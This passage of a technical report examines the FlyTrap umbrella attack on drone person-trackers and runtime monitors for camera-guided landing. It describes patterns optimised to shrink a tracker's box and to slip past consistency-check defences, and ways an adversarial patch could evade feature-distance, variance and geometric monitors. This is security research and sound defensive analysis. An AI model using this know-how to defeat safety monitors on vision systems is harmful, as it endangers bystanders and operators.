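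Only one of the printed umbrellas affected the commercial drones, and it affected all three. It carried the pattern that had transferred best between the open trackers. The success rates are therefore for the best of several attempts, and a pattern made for one tracker would not necessarily work on an unknown product.

The team also ran the control experiment that the flights by Hanfeld and colleagues lacked. In ten tests with a plain black umbrella, none of the three drones reacted, so hiding the person does not explain the result. Brightness does not explain it either, because the umbrellas that failed had similar overall brightness to the one that worked. A recording of the Mini 4 Pro's controller screen shows the tracking box on a small part of the umbrella while the drone flies forward and descends. These observations are good evidence that the pattern caused the approach by shrinking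 the box.

The exact rates are much less certain. For six successes in ten flights, the 95% confidence interval is 26 to 88%, and for eight it is 44 to 97%. The data cannot establish that the HoverAir is easier to attack than the Neo. Zero successes in ten flights is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%.

Xie and colleagues suspect that the two small drones come closer because they lack the Mini 4 Pro's check on the state of the tracking. The difference in starting distance could also explain the result. The Mini 4 Pro started much farther away, so its box would have had to shrink far more to bring it within 0.5 m, and the umbrella that worked was not one of those designed to make the box keep shrinking. Flying all three drones from the same distance would help distinguish between the two explanations.

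### Distance, light, obstacle sensing and the operator

In tests of the open trackers on phone videos, the patterns worked well up to 20 m, the usual limit for person tracking on consumer drones, and some might work at 30 or 40 m. The commercial drones started from only two distances, 12 m and about 2 m. *FlyTrap* mentions police drones with zoom cameras that can follow a vehicle from 4.8 km away, but its experiments provide no evidence about such distances. The umbrella also has to face the camera. In simulation, the effect changed little up to about 10 degrees off-centre but dropped substantially at 30 degrees.

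The Military.com article *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026) describes the attack as working in various weather and lighting conditions. The team varied brightness, contrast and colour digitally when computing the patterns, but the paper gives no separate flight results for bright sun, shade or dusk. The flights took place outdoors, and Bell (2026), in *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones*, describes a demonstration on a campus sports field.

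The paper does not report whether obstacle sensing was switched on. A sensor that detected the umbrella could stop a drone before a collision, which is another possible reason the Mini 4 Pro never came within 0.5 m. Obstacle sensing would do much less to prevent capture, because a drone 9 m from a person has no obstacle to avoid.

The team also does not report any attempt by an operator to take over. An operator who saw the box shrink on the screen could end the tracking, but might have little time. In the recorded flight, the Mini 4 Pro was moving forward at 5 m/s and descending at 2.5 m/s, a combined speed of 5.6 m/s. At that speed, it would get from its starting distance of 12 m to 6 m in about 1.1 seconds, plus the time it needs to accelerate. A drone that starts 2 m away has only 1.5 m to go. The umbrella may not alert the operator. In a survey of 200 people in the United States, 79%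 did not consider it abnormal to use an umbrella on a dry day, and ten picked the patterned umbrella as the most suspicious of nine.

### Consistency checks

The team tested three published defences. Each compares the tracker's output with some other evidence, but none adds a distance sensor.

PercepGuard examines the position and shape of the tracker's box over ten frames and raises an alarm if they do not change as a pedestrian's would. VOGUES compares the box with the output of a separate person detector and checks whether the estimated body positions move like a human body. VisionGuard predicts the drone's movement and checks whether the actual movement differs.

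In response, the researchers computed new patterns that also had to satisfy these checks, for instance by giving the box a person's proportions. The added requirement reduced the attack's score on each tracker by at most about ten percentage points. The table shows how often the first two defences raised an alarm, averaged over the four trackers.

| Situation | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
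| Normal tracking | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Ordinary umbrella | – | 66.3% |
| Original attack | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Attack adapted to the defence | 2.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard detected the original attack moderately well but almost never detected the adapted one. VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time under the adapted attack, but it did so even more often for an ordinary umbrella, so a drone that stopped at every alarm would be of little use around people carrying umbrellas. The team had to adapt VOGUES from multi-object tracking and retrain one of its parts, which may have affected its performance.

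VisionGuard missed the attack at every setting the team tried, including settings at which normal tracking set off the alarm. This test is weaker evidence than the other two because it used only one simulated attack and one simulated normal flight, each lasting about 13 seconds. One reason to expect the failure is that a gradually shrinking box makes the drone accelerate as smoothly as it would when a person walks away. A sudden change would be easier to detect, because if the box halved in length at once, a person 12 m away would seem to have moved another 12 m between two images.

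All these tests assume an attacker who knows both the tracker and the defence. The team did not fly the adapted patterns against the commercial drones, whose internal checks are unknown. Other defences are less developed. The researchers knew of no adversarial training designed for single-object trackers and no method that guarantees a limit on the error. They judged an existing method for cleaning attacked images too slow for a drone in flight. Their conference slides for *FlyTrap* list faster defences as future work.

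### What the manufacturers said

The team informed DJI and HoverAir before publishing. According to *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method*, a DJI spokesperson confirmed to Military.com that the company had received the findings, but declined to comment on the uses described "as our products are not intended for military purposes". The spokesperson did not mention a fix in the published reply. HoverAir is not known to have responded publicly.

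In June 2026, DJI announced that a five-month security assessment by the American company OnDefend had found no problems of medium or higher risk. The assessment covered software, hardware and radio links on the Air 3S and the Matrice 4E, neither of which Xie's team had tested. The announcement's summary does not list attempts to deceive the camera among the tests. Secure software and radio links do not prevent a printed pattern from making the box that a drone follows too small.

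Mondo's *Otkriven ozbiljan propust na DJI dronovima* describes a conventional security flaw in 16 DJI drone models, including the Neo and the Mini 4 Pro. Someone nearby could change settings over Bluetooth without a password because the drones didn't check who had sent a command. A firmware update protects against this. The umbrella sends no commands, so a manufacturer would have to change the tracker or add a check on its output, and neither is known to solve the problem completely.

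### Use outside research

No one is confirmed to have used the FlyTrap umbrella outside the researchers' own tests. Tom's Hardware describes one of the researchers demonstrating it in a field. *The $20 Counter-Drone Tool You Probably Already Own* (Magill, 2026) reports that people could use it to protect themselves from stalking by drone, and that criminals could use it to evade police drones. Neither article documents a case of either use.

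News coverage of one named technique is limited evidence of how common visual attacks are, because it could easily miss a pattern that soldiers or smugglers used without publicity, or a crash whose cause nobody identified. An umbrella that simply hides someone from a drone would not count as such an attack, because hiding someone does not require a pattern that changes the network's estimate.

Radio interference is also distinct from a visual attack. *Jamming* drowns out a radio signal, such as the link to the operator or the signals from navigation satellites. *Spoofing* sends false satellite signals that cause the drone's receiver to calculate a wrong position. The camera images remain correct in both cases, so a jammed or spoofed drone is not evidence of a visual attack.

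After a crash, the flight log alone might not show the cause, because a drone approaching the umbrella records the same forward commands as one following a person who is walking away. Investigators would also need the camera images, preferably with the tracking box, to see what the drone was following.

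## Monitors that flag untrustworthy estimates: camera-guided landing

A *runtime monitor* checks during the flight whether the aircraft should use a network's output. Research on camera-guided landing has produced several detailed monitor designs. In these landing systems, a network finds the runway in the image, and software calculates the aircraft's pose from the positions of the runway's corners by solving the perspective-n-point problem. Because a runway has a fixed, known shape, a monitor has more to check the estimate against than it would on a drone that follows an unfamiliar person.

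### Unusual, wrong or dangerous

A monitor can test whether the image is unusual, whether the network's pose estimate is wrong, or whether the error is dangerous for the manoeuvre. These tests can give different results, as these invented examples illustrate.

| Example | Unusual image? | Wrong estimate? | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow beside a cleared runway; the network finds every corner | Yes | No | No |
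| Clear day; sideways position 5 m off, 5 km before the runway | No | Yes | Not yet, because many later images can correct it |
| Clear day; sideways position 5 m off at touchdown on a strip 20 m wide | No | Yes | Yes |
| New room; the network returns 1.5 m for every image while the person is 1.3 m away | Yes | By only 0.2 m | Yes, because the drone keeps approaching |

A monitor that detects only unusual images would reject the harmless snow and accept the dangerous error at touchdown, while one that detects only large errors would miss the constant output in the last row.

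### Monitors before and after the network

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide monitors into three categories:

- An *operational design domain (ODD) monitor* checks whether the aircraft is operating in the conditions for which its designers built the system, such as clear daylight and a normal approach angle. It can use other sensors for this.
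- An *OOD monitor* compares the image with the training images before the network processes it.
- An *out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor* looks for signs of error in the network's internal features or its output.

None of the three directly measures danger. Dario's team also uses "OOD" more narrowly than most researchers do. Many published OOD detectors use the network's features, so the team classes them as OMS monitors. It also leaves adversarial attacks to OMS monitors, reasoning that an attacked image can look normal. This reasoning fits tiny pixel changes better than a bold printed patch.

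The team tested one monitor of each kind on runway detection, the step that precedes the pose calculation. A small network, YOLOv5-n, drew a box around the runway in images from LARD, a public dataset of landing approaches. The team kept only the 7,868 of LARD's 12,212 synthetic training images that fell within the intended approach angles and distances. It trained the network on 6,410 images of 22 runways, used five other runways for validation, and tested on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 more. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two covered together.

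The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and tilt against the intended approach. The OOD monitor measured the brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and amount of edge detail in each image, and rejected any image with an extreme value. The OMS monitor recorded the range of the network's last-layer features during correct detections, then rejected any detection whose features fell outside that range.

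Without a monitor, the network made an error on 20.2% of the test images. The percentages below follow from the published rates.

| Monitors | Images rejected | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 20.5% | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 10.6% | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OMS | 27.7% | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
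| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors complement each other and together catch about half of the errors. The monitors also reject 39% of the correct results. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 41% of the errors, so the benefit over chance is small. Only the OMS monitor rejected a clearly larger share of errors than of correct results. An ODD monitor can still be worthwhile, because the designers never claimed that the network works outside its intended conditions. The team concludes that such monitors reject too many usable images for safety-critical use.

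The team then added fog, noise, two kinds of blur or extra brightness to the test images. With the mildest noise, the OOD monitor caught every error by rejecting 99.8% of the images, although the network was right on 68% of them. With medium frosted blur, it caught only 16% of the errors. The OMS monitor did worst with the strongest noise, where the network failed on 82% of the images and the monitor caught 6% of those failures. This may be because the OMS monitor examines the features of detected runways, so it has nothing to examine when the network misses the runway.

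### Distance in feature space

A common way to detect unfamiliar images is to compare the network's internal features with those of the training images. Let *φ* be the list of features for a new image, *μ* the mean of these features over the training images, and Σ their covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The *Mahalanobis distance* is

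*D*(*φ*) = √[(*φ* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*φ* − *μ*)]

With one feature, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, it also accounts for correlations between them. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.8 from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. If the features follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 3.0 accepts 99% of familiar images. It would accept (2, 2) and reject (2, −2), because features this large almost never have opposite signs in the training data.

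For PULP-Frontnet, the matrix would need about 1.8 million different entries to describe 1,920 features, and a few thousand training images would give only a rough estimate of them. The distance may also stay small in a new room if training has discarded the information that distinguishes that room from the old one. Yang and colleagues found that some classifiers lose information about domains in this way. A large distance does not prove that the pose estimate is wrong.

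### Disagreement within an ensemble

An *ensemble* is a group of networks that developers train for the same task, for example from different random starting weights. Its estimate is the average *D̄* of the individual estimates, and the spread serves as a warning:

*s*² = [(*D̂*₁ − *D̄*)² + … + (*D̂*_M − *D̄*)²]/*M*

Five distance estimates of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 m have a spread *s* of 0.06 m. Estimates of 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8 m have the same average but a spread of 0.57 m. Training makes the networks agree on images like those in the training data, but their different starting weights can lead to different answers on other images.

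An ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members share, and networks trained on the same images may learn the same shortcut. If the drift towards the best constant output that Kang and colleagues reported also occurs in pose networks, all five could return the same typical pose in an unfamiliar room, and the spread of their estimates would be small. Running five networks also takes five times the computation, which would reduce PULP-Frontnet's 48 images per second to fewer than ten.

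### Predicted variance

A single network can output an estimate of its own error. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained networks to locate the four corners of a runway and to output a standard deviation for each coordinate. The standard loss for this purpose, for a true coordinate *y*, an estimate *μ* and a predicted standard deviation *σ*, is

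loss = (*y* − *μ*)²/(2*σ*²) + ln *σ*

If the estimate is 2 pixels off, the loss is 2.0 for *σ* = 1, 1.2 for *σ* = 2 and 1.5 for *σ* = 4. The loss is lowest when *σ* equals the size of the error, so training rewards large values of *σ* on images where large errors are likely.

On 1,261 LARD validation images, the smallest network had an average error of 0.80 pixels and typically predicted a standard deviation of about 1 pixel. The predicted standard deviations matched the real errors well, although the researchers suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety. They describe splitting the training and validation images at random, so the same runway may appear in both sets. Dario's team avoided such a split because images of the same runway are too similar. Valentin's results are therefore good evidence for familiar runways but weaker evidence for new ones.

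The network learns *σ* from the training images, just as it learns the coordinates. Valentin and colleagues warn that on OOD images the network may be highly confident and severely wrong. Kang and colleagues found that predicted standard deviations tend to rise on very unfamiliar images. However, a misleading cue could still produce a wrong position with a small *σ*.

### Geometric consistency

To catch confident errors, Valentin's team adapted *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring* (RAIM), a check from satellite navigation. A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can test whether all the measured distances fit a single position. The runway version has four steps:

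1. The network estimates the four corners and their standard deviations.
2. The software finds the aircraft pose that fits these corners best.
3. It calculates where the corners would appear in an image taken from that pose.
4. It divides each remaining mismatch by the predicted standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. If the sum is too large, it rejects the estimate.

Four corners provide eight coordinates, and the pose has six unknowns, which leaves two for checking. If the network's errors are independent and follow the predicted normal distributions, the sum exceeds 9.2 in 1% of sound images and 13.8 in 0.1%. Developers can therefore choose the false-alarm rate in advance, but the actual rate will be higher if the predicted standard deviations are too small. If they are too large, the monitor misses more errors.

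The team tested the check by moving the far end of the runway by 184 m in the network's predictions. No aircraft pose fits both the shifted corners and the correct ones, and the sums for the altered predictions were clearly separate from those for the unaltered predictions. The test used only stored images and one type of error.

Errors that fit a possible pose go undetected. Suppose all four corners shift 10 pixels to the right in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A camera turned by about 0.6 degrees would produce almost the same picture, so the mismatch is close to zero. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check fails completely if the corner errors are perfectly correlated. A pose has six unknowns, so six of the eight independent ways in which the coordinates can be slightly wrong correspond to a different pose. Extra keypoints make an error less likely to fit a possible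 pose by chance, but they can't detect an error that does.

PULP-Frontnet cannot use this check at all. It outputs four numbers for four unknowns, so there is nothing left over to compare.

### Learning which mismatches indicate a failure

Chan (2026), in *Detecting Pose Estimation Failures via Keypoint Self-Consistency*, replaced the fixed formula with a small classifier that estimates the probability of a failure. Its inputs are the distances between all pairs of predicted keypoints, the mismatch between each keypoint and where the calculated pose places it, and the keypoint network's confidence in each point. Chan used 1,214 images from LINEMOD Occluded, a dataset of eight household objects that partly hide one another. Chan trained the classifier on one fifth of the images and tested it on the rest, repeating this for each fifth.

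In one test, a pose counted as a failure if its rotation was off by more than 5 degrees, and 51% of the poses failed. In another, the threshold was 10 degrees, and 20% failed. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure receives a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct pose. Random warning scores would give an AUROC of 50%.

| Method | AUROC, 5-degree limit | AUROC, 10-degree limit | Time per image (ms) |
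|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest keypoint confidence | 66.3% | 79.6% | 330 |
| Conformal keypoint prediction | 71.2% | 81.9% | 2,030 |
| Classifier, confidences only | 79.8% | 88.5% | – |
| Classifier, confidences and geometry | 83.0% | 90.5% | 374 |
| Classifier, with rendered views added | 82.7% | 91.0% | 1,220 |

*Conformal prediction* uses a set of labelled images to draw a region around each keypoint that contains the true point with a chosen probability. The software then samples 50 poses that fit these regions, which explains the long computing time.

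Most of the classifier's improvement over the simplest method came from learning how to weigh the confidences, although Chan attributes its success to geometric consistency. With the 5-degree limit, learned weighting accounts for 13.5 of the 16.8 percentage points gained, and geometry added about three. With the 10-degree limit, geometry added about two points.

A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee reliable alarms when failures are rare. For one object, a toy drill, only 43 of 1,214 poses were off by more than 10 degrees. The classifier's F₁ score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, was 49% for the drill and averaged 68% over all eight objects.

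The study covers only rotation errors, and the classifier's training images came from the same dataset as the test images. A drone in a new setting would first need some images with known poses, much as it would to adapt its pose network to a new room.

### Detecting changes that affect the task

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, judge an unfamiliar environment by how well the robot performs in it. After each run, the robot calculates a cost between 0 and 1. For a drone that avoids obstacles, the cost in the main simulations was

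cost = max(0, 1 − smallest distance to an obstacle/0.5 m)

Passing an obstacle at 0.4 m costs 0.2, and hitting it costs 1. The training method provides an upper bound *B* on the average cost in environments like those in training. If the average cost over *n* new environments is *C*, and *C* is above *B*, the probability of seeing such a high average without a harmful shift is at most

exp(−2*n*(*C* − *B*)²)

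With *B* = 0.2 and *C* = 0.6, this is 20% after five environments and 4% after ten. A detector with a 5% limit would raise the alarm only in the second case. The detector uses the same approach to test whether an environment is no harder than the training environments, and it returns "unknown" if the evidence supports neither conclusion.

Farid's team used 20,000 simulated obstacle fields to train a policy for a Parrot Swing, a small hybrid of quadrotor and aeroplane. The policy uses a 50×50 depth image to choose among pre-recorded manoeuvres, so it does not estimate a pose. In tests with 2,000 sets of ten environments at each level of difficulty, the detectors never confused harder environments with equally easy ones, but often returned "unknown" near the boundary. Two standard detectors based on the network's output scores detected harmful changes about as well, but also raised alarms at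 harmless ones. The team also flew the real drone in wind and among different densities of obstacles, and reports that a handful of trials was enough to detect a shift.

The guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- The training environments are independent samples from one distribution, and the new environments are independent samples from one distribution, which may be different.
- The robot can measure its cost after every run, and the cost stays between 0 and 1.
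- The policy comes from the team's training method, which supplies the bound, and does not change during the test.

Ten flights down the same corridor violate the first assumption, as do environments that an attacker selects in response to earlier flights. The guarantees also apply only to the average over a set of environments, and the drone has to fly in those environments before the detector can produce a result. The method therefore cannot reject an individual bad image or prevent the first collision.

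### How often a monitor raises a false alarm

A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 1,800 a minute, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean 18 false alarms a minute. An aeroplane flying the last three nautical miles at 70 m/s takes about 79 seconds, so it would have about 24 false alarms on every approach.

Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it catches most errors. Suppose 100 of 100,000 estimates are wrong, and the monitor flags 90% of the wrong estimates and 1% of the correct ones. It raises 90 justified alarms and 999 false ones, so 92% of its alarms are false.

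Successive images are nearly identical, so an unusual shadow that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next two as well. Requiring three alarms in a row therefore helps less than it would if the images were independent. In that case, with a 1% false-alarm rate, the probability of three false alarms in a row would be one in a million, or about one case every nine hours. The rule also delays the response to a real error by two images.

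### Errors that pass a filter gate

Some tracking systems put a *gate* in front of the Kalman filter. The filter predicts the next position, and the gate rejects any estimate too far from the prediction. With a gate of 0.75 m, the filter ignores a sudden error of 1 m.

The same error can pass the gate if it builds up in ten steps of 0.1 m. Suppose a simplified filter tracks only the position of a stationary person and moves halfway towards each accepted estimate. The gap between the prediction and the next estimate never exceeds 0.2 m, so the gate accepts all ten estimates. After the tenth, the filtered position is wrong by 0.9 m. If the filter moves only a tenth of the way each time, the gap peaks at 0.65 m, which is still inside the gate.

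At 30 images a second, ten steps of 10 cm look like a person moving at 3 m/s, which a limit on walking speed could catch. Fifty steps of 2 cm produce the same total error at an apparent 0.6 m/s, the pace of a slow walk. When the false pattern disappears, the first correct estimate differs from the filter's position by almost 1 m, and the gate rejects it. The gate can therefore keep the filter at a wrong position unless it widens after several rejections.

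A better filter does not remove errors in the network's estimates either. Pliska, Vrba and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agile Vision-Based Multi-UAV Flight*, compared nine filters that track one drone from camera images. On recordings of a real Phantom 4, every filter had an average position error between 0.130 and 0.132 m. Some filters also used the observed drone's tilt, which reduced velocity errors by about 40%, but position accuracy depended mainly on the detector.

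### Why an optimised patch may escape

Developers usually set a monitor's threshold using natural images and disturbances such as fog, so the resulting false-alarm and detection rates apply to those conditions. An attacker designing a patch can include the monitor's score in the search as well as the pose error, to look for patterns that produce a wrong pose without raising an alarm.

An adversarial patch may get past each kind of monitor. A patch with the same average brightness as the wall behind it leaves the image's average brightness unchanged. If the patch produces features that the network associates with people, the distance in feature space may be small. The attacked network also outputs the predicted standard deviation, so the same patch can lower it, just as the umbrella patterns produced a high confidence score. An ensemble is harder to attack, but an attacker can compute one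 patch that works against all its members. A geometric check accepts any set of keypoints that fits a possible pose.

The evidence for this comes mostly from other tasks. In the *FlyTrap* tests, one consistency check almost never detected patterns computed to evade it. Farid and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that common OOD detectors for classifiers are often vulnerable to attacks. In the landing studies, Dario's team tested blur, fog, noise and brightness changes, and Valentin's team moved one end of the runway. Neither team tested optimised patches, so their detection rates cannot be applied to an attacker who knows the monitor.

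### What the aircraft does after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the aircraft has something safer to do. If the monitor outputs a reliable failure probability *p*, the choice can follow a simple rule:

use the fallback if *p* × cost of a bad estimate > cost of the fallback

If a crash is 100 times as bad as an interrupted landing, the aircraft should break off the landing whenever *p* exceeds 1%. This rule requires accurate probabilities, which are hardest to obtain for unfamiliar images.

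The easiest response to a flagged estimate is to estimate the pose again from another image, as Chan suggests. This helps with brief glare but not with a pattern that stays in view.

**Other sensors** let the flight continue but add weight and use power, as Crupi's depth sensor does on the Crazyflie. Satellite navigation is light, but it works poorly indoors and is vulnerable to jamming.

**Hovering** suits a small quadrotor if it can hold its position using another sensor. But hovering drains the battery and is not always safe near people, because someone walking at 1.3 m/s reaches a drone 1.3 m away in one second.

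**A go-around**, in which the aircraft climbs away and begins a new approach, takes time and energy. If fog caused the alarm, the next approach may end the same way. The alarm also has to come early enough for the aircraft to climb away safely. An aeroplane descending at 3 degrees and 70 m/s loses about 7 m of height in a two-second delay.

A human pilot can use information that the monitor lacks, but needs time to understand the situation. The umbrella attack would have left the pilot very little time. A pilot who receives 18 false alarms a minute will probably start to ignore them.

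A fallback also means that an attacker who can't control the drone's path may still be able to force the drone to stop by triggering the monitor.

### What aviation regulators ask

Machine learning guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires developers to define the ODD, including limits on environment, location and time of day. Dario and colleagues cite EASA among the authorities that stress the need for OOD monitoring. *CoDANN II*, an earlier report by EASA and the aviation software company Daedalean, includes OOD data and the validation of uncertainty estimates in its safety assessment.

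EASA proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The proposal responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026. The 2025 text is a consultation draft, so it does not bind manufacturers.

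According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA's framework sets high-level objectives but gives developers limited guidance on turning assumptions about a flight into requirements and evidence for a particular network. Valentin and colleagues say that their uncertainty estimates and geometric check meet only a fraction of the requirements. Full compliance would require testing both across many operating conditions, and the researchers call for further studies on real-world images.
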